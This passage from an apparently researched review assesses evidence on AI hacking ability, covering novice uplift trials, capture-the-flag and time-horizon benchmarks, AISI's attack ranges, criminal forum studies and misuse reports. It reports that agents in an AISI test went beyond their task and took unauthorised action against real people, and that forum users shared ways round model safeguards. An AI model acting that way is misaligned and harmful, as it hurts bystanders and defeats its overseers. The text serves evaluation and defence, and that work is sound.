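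Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone on the network once. It scored 76, more than the average for people who used it, but it found nothing on internal systems. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either alone. People with AI clearly got further than people without it, but one run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. Seven of the 20 people who used AI also found nothing on internal systems, so an agent with the same chance of success would fail 35% of the time.

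Even so, the result complicates the interpretation of RAND's retest. An agent that completes a set of hacking challenges may follow an unproductive route on a more open-ended task, and a person can redirect it. One participant moved the agent from a target where it had stalled to the application that led into the internal network, while the agent working alone stayed on the first target. A model-only test can therefore understate what a person could do with the model.

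### How quickly a trial goes out of date

RAND's trial used models from 2025, ended in January 2026 and was published on 28 May. The retest reflected what AI could do in April. By the time the trial was published, publicly available agents could already complete challenges that nearly all of its participants had failed.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a rough idea of the pace of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would nearly quadruple in the nine months between August 2025 and May 2026. At the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated in November 2025, it would slightly more than double. Newer models then exceeded AISI's projections.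 Progress has continued since the retest, and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat AISI's most difficult simulated network.

A finding that AI gives little help goes out of date faster than a finding that it helps a lot, because later models will usually help at least as much. RAND's trial still shows what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but it is not evidence that the agents of late 2026 pose little risk. Its refusal figures apply only to the models tested and the safeguards they had. The finding about onboarding might hold for longer if chatbots still mainly help people get started, but getting started could become a much smaller obstacle if an agent does most of the work.

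Researchers can learn more from a trial after it ends if they keep its transcripts. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the biology trial described above. The original analysis of one task counted 56 of 60 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. More participants than first thought had therefore failed before the hands-on work, at a step where models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the transcripts cannot show how people would have responded to the better advice.

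Control groups without AI are also becoming less representative of how people work. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing and found that 95% had used AI for it in the past year. People who normally rely on AI may do worse without it than people who never relied on it. If uplift means improvement over the tools already available, the fairest control group for a new model may be people using last year's model.

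A new trial could answer much of what the retest left open. It would randomly assign novices to four groups: no AI, an older chatbot, a newer chatbot, and an agent running the same model as the newer chatbot. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show the effect of the newer model, and comparing the newer chatbot with the agent would show the effect of the agent. Running the agent alone many times would show whether the novices added anything. For the trial to be useful for judging real attacks, the targets would also need active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including them because RAND's challenges used passive, vulnerable systems, and AI may be helping defenders too. They warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

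## Hacking puzzles and simulated company networks

In RAND's retest, an agent did the hacking without human help. Many tests of hacking ability have always worked this way. The evaluators give a model a computer, a target and a goal, and record whether it succeeds. The targets range from puzzles that take an expert a few minutes to simulated company networks that would take an expert days.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

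A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking puzzle. Its designer hides a string of characters, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. Marking is easy because a program can compare the submitted string with the real one. Nobody has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, a judgment that caused many of the errors in ratings of malicious content.

AISI sorts its challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

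A model could average 73% by solving every challenge about three times in four, or by always solving about three quarters of the challenges and never solving the rest. The first kind of model would be much more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because it would almost certainly solve any given challenge within five attempts, while the second would keep failing on the same challenges.

Capture-the-flag challenges also differ from real targets. The player knows that a solution exists, while an attacker probing a company's network may be looking for a way in that isn't there. People often publish solutions to old challenges, and these solutions can end up in a model's training data. AISI notes that even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack can link dozens of steps across many machines.

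Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own errors. Tests of single tasks miss these failures, so on this point they should overstate how well a model can carry out a whole attack. Irregular concludes the opposite, that such tests "underestimate operational risk".

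### From solve rates to a time horizon

The share of challenges a model solves depends on which challenges the testers chose. Adding fifty easy puzzles would raise every model's score without changing what any model can do. A time horizon partly avoids this problem by measuring a challenge's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in 2025.

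Lyptus Research applied it to hacking in 2026. Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, describes Lyptus as a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia and says that ten professional security practitioners took part in the study. The method has six steps:

1. Collect tasks that vary widely in length.
2. Have experts do the tasks, and record how long they take.
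3. Have each model attempt the same tasks, and record which ones it solves.
4. For each model, fit a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes 50%. That is the model's 50% time horizon.
6. Plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates, and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

The tasks need to vary in length because if a model solves all of them, or none, the results give almost no information about where its curve passes 50%. A forerunner of the Lyptus study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, combined five sets of tasks for this reason. Two sets contained terminal commands that take a person less than a minute, and three contained capture-the-flag challenges, some of which take hours.

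The curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics problems, gives a formula that can be rewritten as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. Fitting finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the formula gives ½ for any *b*.

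Suppose a model has a horizon of three hours and *b* is 1. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes an expert | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 45 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 20% |
| 27 hours | 10% |

The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are 45 minutes long. This length, its 80% horizon, is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the curve were steeper, with *b* equal to 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon.

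Lyptus got a similar result. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models in its study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take experts about three hours. Each model had a budget of two million tokens.

### How firm the three hours are

A three-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take an expert. It does not mean that a model can work for three hours or needs three hours to finish, and a model might solve such a task in ten minutes.

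A time horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines a horizon relative to the collection of tasks the evaluators drew from. A model could have a horizon of ten hours on puzzles about web applications and one hour on puzzles about encryption, and a test that mixed the two would give a figure in between.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on its token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus results, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated its failed tasks with ten million tokens. At the growth rate Lyptus measured for recent models, an increase that large would take about ten months. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because the model got another chance at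 tasks it had failed through bad luck but kept its lucky successes. Repeating every task with the larger budget would remove this bias.

Earlier work gives another reason to treat the figure as approximate. Peters (2025) reports in *extending cyber task horizons* that the forerunner study found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached roughly 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. Lyptus estimated three hours, ten times as long. Models may have improved faster than the trend, but a gap that large probably also reflects changes in the method. For instance, the 2025 study gave each model one attempt at each task.

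The human times are another source of error. The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if the ten experts were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every model's horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. An error that affected only the longest tasks would distort the trend more, because the newest models' horizons depend mostly on those tasks.

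Using a horizon to predict success on much longer attacks is also risky. In 2025, the researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple theory that each minute of human work in a task carries the same risk that the model fails. A model with a three-hour horizon would then succeed on 25% of six-hour tasks and 12.5% of nine-hour tasks. This theory and the logistic curve in the table above both give a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks, but on 20-hour tasks the theory gives 1% and the curve gives 13%.

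Later analyses fitted the data better by assuming that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted that the constant-risk theory was probably wrong. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve cannot show whether the risk falls within a task. The same pattern would appear if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks suited the model much better than others. Most failures would then come from the unsuitable tasks, and the model would seem more reliable the longer it worked.

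### How fast the horizon is growing

Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two AISI estimates above come from a set of cyber tasks that AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls "narrow".

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
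| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both of AISI's trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend, which is reasonable with so few models.

The horizons themselves are harder to compare than the doubling times because AISI uses an 80% success rate and Lyptus uses 50%. With about the same number of tokens, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly two hours and Lyptus estimated roughly three. If *b* is 1, two hours at 80% corresponds to eight hours at 50%, so the models AISI tested did considerably better on AISI's tasks than the models Lyptus tested did on Lyptus's. The different success rates don't affect the doubling times as long as *b* stays about the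 same from one model to the next, because the 80% and 50% horizons then grow at the same rate.

A fixed token budget probably makes the growth look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on seven sets of tasks, two of them in cybersecurity. They found that newer models usually reach higher performance with large budgets, and that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what leading models can do. A limit of two million tokens may have made little difference to the models of 2024 but held back those of 2026. But someone who can afford only two million tokens would see the slower growth.

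### Saturation

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. ExploitBench, the set of 41 exploit-development tasks described earlier, became saturated within months. Leading US models averaged 76.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the model scored 100%.

A perfect score on a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and it may overstate what the model can do with unfamiliar targets. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. To separate these explanations, researchers could test a model trained before either set of flaws became public. If it also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty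 would be the more likely cause.

Small differences near the top of a scale can hide large differences in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single-skill challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

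GPT-6 Astra cannot improve on the first two scores, even if it is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models still have plenty of room to improve only on the evasion challenges.

Saturation also affects time horizons. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in a collection, its fitted success rate falls to 50% only at lengths beyond those tested. The horizon is then an extrapolation, and a few successes or failures can change it a lot.

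David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, reports the same problem in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). He says Armadin's hacking agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that existing tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals". Armadin's business is testing systems by attacking them with AI, so it benefits if people believe its agents have outgrown the tests, but the scores from OpenAI and Irregular also suggest that agents are outgrowing them.

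Evaluators can replace a saturated test with new tasks of the same kind, as the rebuilt ExploitBench does, or with longer ones. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues for doing both, because a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. AISI has used increasingly difficult cyber ranges.

### AISI's first two ranges

The Last Ones, the weakly defended company network described earlier, was AISI's first range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counts how many steps each model completes, so it can compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

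Most of the gap between these averages comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. There may be a difficult stretch around the middle of the attack that Mythos Preview sometimes got past. The steps also vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 has not necessarily done half the work.

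The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system of the kind that runs factories and power plants. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

The newer version that later completed both ranges succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 3 of 10 at Cooling Tower, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This difference is weak evidence that the newer version was better at that range, because with only 10 attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

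Results on both ranges also depended on the token budget. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off within the budgets it tested.

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for telling the best models apart. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, attack-detection software on individual machines, and responses to attacks as they happen.

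### Zero Energy

AISI reported the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, dedicated machines for administrators, and software that protects individual computers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that designing, building and securing the range took five months.

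Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately built route for an attacker to follow. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and use a route by themselves in a network whose designers had tried to leave no way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave them no instructions beyond this goal.

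| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens. Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it was faster.

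AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber capability.

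The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest part of the evidence. That model averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its failures show that the range was not trivially easy and that a nearly saturated test can miss large differences between models. AISI tested all three models on the same range with their safeguards off, so most weaknesses in the range would affect each model's success rate more than the gap between the models.

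Twelve successes in twelve runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A larger uncertainty comes from using the same network for every run. If every successful run relied on the same oversight in the network's design, the results would show that the models reliably find that oversight, but would tell us much less about how often they could break into other companies. One run on each of twelve networks would have been better evidence of that, though building them would have cost far more.

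### Which way the caveats push the result

AISI listed many differences between the test and a real attack. Some made the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others made them look less dangerous.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary user could do |
| Nobody responding to alarms | Overstates success against a staffed security team |
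| Some Windows protections off | Overstates |
| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Overstates for well-maintained networks |
| Unintended access to internal systems | Overstates |
| One narrow goal | Overstates ability to carry out a whole attack |
| No real users, old systems or cloud services | Unclear |
| Room for better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance | Understates |

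#### Safeguards

The test shows what the models could do for someone who got past their safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. The results apply more directly to someone who obtains an equally capable model without safeguards. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts one open-weight model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, so such a model may soon be available.

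#### Defenders

Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems investigated alarms or tried to remove the intruder. AISI had planned in April to include that kind of response, so the range meets only part of its plan. The lack of such a response is probably the most important caveat, because the models experimented on the network for hours, which tends to attract attention.

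The effect could be large. As an illustration, if defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour, the fastest run, at just over five hours, would escape detection about 76% of the time, a run of 15.4 hours about 45% of the time, and a run of 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Two models with the same perfect score in an undefended range could do very differently against defenders. The illustration also assumes that the models would behave the same way with defenders present, but a model told to stay hidden might work more slowly and quietly. Irregular's evasion scores, about 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, suggest that staying hidden is still a relative weakness.

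#### Missing protections and the head start

AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The network also lacked recent updates when the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran in November. Many real organisations are at least two months behind with updates, so the missing updates make the range easier to attack than a well-maintained network, but perhaps not than a typical one.

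The head start came from a mistake in the network's configuration. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected internal ones, but the mistake let them skip that stage. If they had needed to complete it and had succeeded 60% of the time, their overall success rate would have been about 60% instead of 100%. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would do against the network that AISI and its partners designed, and finding out would require correcting the mistake and running the test again. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, though, and finding them is part of an attacker's work.

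Irregular was more cautious than AISI about GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The two evaluations are compatible if a fully hardened target has protections that Zero Energy lacked.

#### The goal and the kind of network

The models were counted as successful once they obtained a single administrator credential. A criminal would still have to find and remove valuable data, or disrupt the company's work, without being stopped. Those steps may be fairly easy for an intruder with administrative control of an undefended network, so the narrow goal probably inflates the result less than the lack of defenders does.

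The network was also small, and all of its systems ran on the company's own machines. AISI calls this unusual, since most organisations rely on cloud services, including for managing logins. A more typical network could be easier or harder to attack. Attackers would have more ways in, because real employees can fall for phishing and old, forgotten systems often have known flaws. But employees also report strange behaviour, a cloud provider may have better security than its customers, and a large network takes longer to explore.

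#### Better scaffolds and human help

AISI says that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. The two newer models already solved every completed run, so these changes could not raise their success rates on this range. The changes could still make the attacks faster and cheaper, allow GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed, or help the newer models with a harder network. AISI did not directly measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

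Given these caveats, a success rate near 100% is probably too high for well-defended companies, perhaps by a great deal. The caveats do much less to weaken the finding that models improved sharply within the year. The two strongest models AISI tested also get the same score on yet another range. Time and cost still distinguish them, but a future evaluation will need defenders, a more secure network, or both.

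### Realism against containment

More realistic tests also carry more risk. Real attackers can use the internet to read documentation and download tools, so a model without internet access may do worse in a test than it would in a real attack. But giving the model access means it can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July 2026. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

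That is 8% of the runs, but every run used the same challenge, so the rate for other tests could be much lower or higher. Even a low rate would be a serious problem at the scale of modern evaluations. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 capture-the-flag challenges with five attempts at each, which takes 355 runs per model. If one run in a hundred went wrong, testing a single model would cause three or four incidents.

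Restricting internet access lowers this risk but makes the test less realistic. It also prevents an agent from cheating by finding a published solution to its puzzle online. The loss of realism matters most for attacks that depend on outside information or services, such as those that involve researching a company's staff, and less for self-contained puzzles. Evaluators can recover some of the realism by giving agents stored copies of useful web pages and a fixed set of tools, but they then have to guess what an attacker's agent would have looked for.

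## Records of what criminals do with AI

Criminals may ignore a model that can break into a simulated company, because they can't get access to it, don't trust it or already have something that works. Researchers study conversations on criminal forums, reports by companies that catch attackers, and counts of the software flaws that attackers exploit to learn whether criminals use AI and for what. The forums suggest that AI has changed fraud more than hacking, while the companies describe hackers who rely on it heavily. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sources cover different criminals.

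### Searching 100 million posts

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The paper came out in March, and a later version added data up to 10 July 2026.

The researchers searched for words such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. They kept every thread with at least one matching post, which gave 808,526 threads. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. The search list included broad words such as "model", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI, and their number doesn't measure criminals' interest in it.

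Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, so the researchers could follow each topic over time. When they checked six boards devoted to AI, they found that the software had failed to place 43.7% of the threads there in any topic, so its counts are better for showing trends than totals.

Most of the findings come from people reading the discussions. Two people analysed 300 threads chosen at random, 300 chosen from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as being about vibe coding. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

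About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but because the researchers had asked it for vibe coding, its selection entirely missed more common uses of AI that appeared in the other samples. A study that relied on the model alone would have greatly exaggerated how much of criminals' AI use is programming.

### What forum users did with AI

Most practical use was in schemes that criminals had already automated. People who earn advertising money from low-quality websites used models to mass-produce text. Others generated and sold e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once or clone voices. These schemes still took a lot of human work, such as rewriting text so that search engines would not demote it.

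AI also hurt some of the same businesses. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought potential victims were turning to chatbots for company.

In programming, models mostly helped people who could already program. They used models for ordinary tasks, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects, where they had previously searched the web for an error message. Beginners struggled because they could not tell which part of the code had broken. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of forum users discovering new vulnerabilities with a model or using one to meaningfully improve malware.

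Instead of using AI, beginners could also turn to the many free or cheap ready-made attack scripts on the forums. Their lack of success with AI is consistent with RAND's trial of novices.

Forum users were very interested in "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. Many asked for free access, but few described achieving anything with it. Users also shared ways around the safeguards of mainstream models, and from late 2024 they complained that these stopped working within a week or even days. Some switched to open models, which they found slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people get past them. That conclusion depends on open models staying well behind, which may not last, since Lyptus estimates that they trail by less than six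 months in hacking ability.

Forum users began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January 2026, but again mostly for generic code. Beginners kept complaining, and people who finished a project often could not make money from it. Agents mainly handled dull administrative work and ran bots.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Of the 575 threads the researchers read from the extended sample, 548 were selected using a language model's labels, the method that had previously over-represented vibe coding. This makes it less certain that vibe coding became common. The finding that beginners struggled is less affected, because a sample with more vibe coding should also include more of any successes.

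A study of fraud posts on the dark-web forum Dread, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), finds a similar pattern. It divides fraud into six stages, and most of the AI discussion falls in the stage called "capability". The stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contain only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. The study concludes that its data only partly support the common claim that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime. But a fraudster has more reason to ask about tools in public than to describe a theft, so the later stages may involve more AI than the posts suggest.

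### Two scenarios for comparison

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures, which they treat as the largest and smallest effects AI might have on cybercrime.

In the most extreme scenario, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (a name from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*), AI agents run most of a criminal business, and sellers package it as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can operate. The researchers expect even this scenario to have limits, because the automated gangs would compete for the same infected computers, servers and customers.

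In the scenario with the least change, called "vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their business models stay much the same. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive but spend part of the time they save checking the model's code. Some beginners enter the market with fragile programs they don't understand.

The researchers see elements of both. Skilled criminals use coding assistants much as expected under vibercrime, and the people who run large networks of bots and spam websites have a little in common with the automated gangs. But even vibercrime, the supposed minimum, depends on AI lowering the skill barrier enough to bring in new people, and the forums show little sign of that.

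### Why silence on a forum is hard to interpret

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses a good deal of serious crime. State hackers and organised gangs have little reason to discuss their methods there, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invite-only groups or private communication. Some discussion may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The findings therefore apply mainly to less capable attackers.

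Successful use of AI can also make people post less. A beginner who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer needs to ask the forum, and someone with a profitable method may keep it secret. The researchers reply that real gains would have produced a trade in AI-based tools, guides and services, as earlier innovations did. They saw people sharing methods for spam websites, where AI was useful, so successful adoption can be visible on the forums.

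The argument is weaker where an ordinary commercial product is good enough. When users asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed. A lack of specialised tools could therefore mean either that AI is useless to hackers or that it works without adaptation.

A decline in discussion is just as ambiguous. Threads about writing articles with AI became less common over time, and the researchers suggest this may be because the methods worked and people stopped needing advice. Threads about dark AI also became less common, which the researchers associate with disappointment. Both explanations are plausible because the researchers read the threads, but the thread counts alone would not support either.

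The data also end before the release of the two models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range. By then, RAND had shown that agents could complete challenges that nearly everyone in its trial failed. Criminals usually take time to adopt new technology, so forum posts from the first half of 2026 may be weak evidence of how they will use these models.

### Reports from companies that catch attackers

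AI developers can see activity that forum researchers can't, because attackers type their requests into the developers' systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish accounts of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these operations included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic argues in the report that AI has removed the skill advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals.

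Anthropic's findings and the forum study could both be right about the people they observed, even though they seem to contradict each other. If AI greatly helped one criminal in a thousand, Anthropic's investigators might find several striking cases while the average forum user noticed no change. The cases show that some attackers get substantial help, but not how common this is.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. The total would be about 1,700 if it caught half of them, or more than 16,000 if it caught one in twenty.

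Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use among the banned accounts was making offensive tools such as malware, at 67.3%. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and a request for malware is much easier to recognise than a request for help with an ordinary website that serves a fraud. The forum study found that criminals mostly wanted generic code. The 67.3% therefore probably overstates malware's share of all criminal use.

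Changes in detection also make it hard to track trends. After this analysis, Anthropic updated its automated classifiers and extended its monitoring to cover the risky behaviour it had found. Later reports could therefore contain more such cases even if attackers were doing the same things as before.

#### An exploit that looked machine-written

Security teams that discover an attack after it happens often have to guess whether AI was involved. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale, but the group's own mistakes probably interfered.

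Google had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, partly because the code had textbook formatting and a severity score that a model seemed to have made up. The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. An attacker who tidied up the code would have left fewer clues, so this kind of detection is more likely to catch careless users of AI.

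The case also shows how much forums can miss. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, even though their data run past the date of Google's report. In the title of its November update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers' use of agents has crossed "a significant threshold", but the forum data end four months too early to test that claim.

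#### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described the best-known case, which it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of the company's account, the attackers used its coding assistant to coordinate widely available open-source tools, which let them work on a larger scale. They did not use it to invent new techniques.

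Within the month, the journalist Dan Goodin reported that researchers doubted the claim that the attack was 90% autonomous. Hughes and colleagues, citing his article, add that the attackers often failed and that many experts doubted that the efficiency gains made much difference.

Such a campaign can still do harm even if most attempts fail. If AI took over 90% of the attackers' working hours, the same staff could attack ten times as many targets. They would then break into five times as many organisations if each attempt became half as likely to succeed, but no more than before if each became a tenth as likely. The failure rate therefore matters only in comparison with what the same people achieved before, which can't be determined from the critics' point.

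If the 90% is a share of commands rather than hours, a few slow human decisions could still take up most of the time, and AI would save much less of it. Older tools can also run many commands automatically, so attackers might have automated part of the 90% without AI.

#### Who gains from the story

Security companies sell protection, so they have a reason to present an experiment by a few attackers as a major threat. AI developers have more mixed incentives, because publishing a dramatic case advertises their model's power and their own vigilance but also exposes them to blame for the harm. Outsiders usually cannot check either kind of report because the underlying data are private.

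Hughes and colleagues have no products to sell, and other academics can apply to use their data. But they openly criticize the AI industry and advise policymakers not to panic, so their views may also influence their conclusions.

### Counting exploited vulnerabilities

Vulnerability statistics do not depend on criminals talking or on AI companies catching them. When someone discloses a software flaw, an authorised organisation normally gives it a public identifier, called a CVE. Other organisations keep lists of the flaws that attackers have exploited.

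VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new security flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, and believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The share of flaws that are exploited has remained near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

Defenders' workload depends on how many flaws are exploited rather than on the percentage. If the number of published flaws doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, 50,000 published flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400.

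The rise in the available counts is somewhat smaller than that. The table uses a slightly lower count of published flaws, from the tracking site CVE.ICU, because that count covers both years.

| Count | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Monthly rate in 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws, CVE.ICU | 48,150 | 97,664 (mid-November) | 2.3 times |
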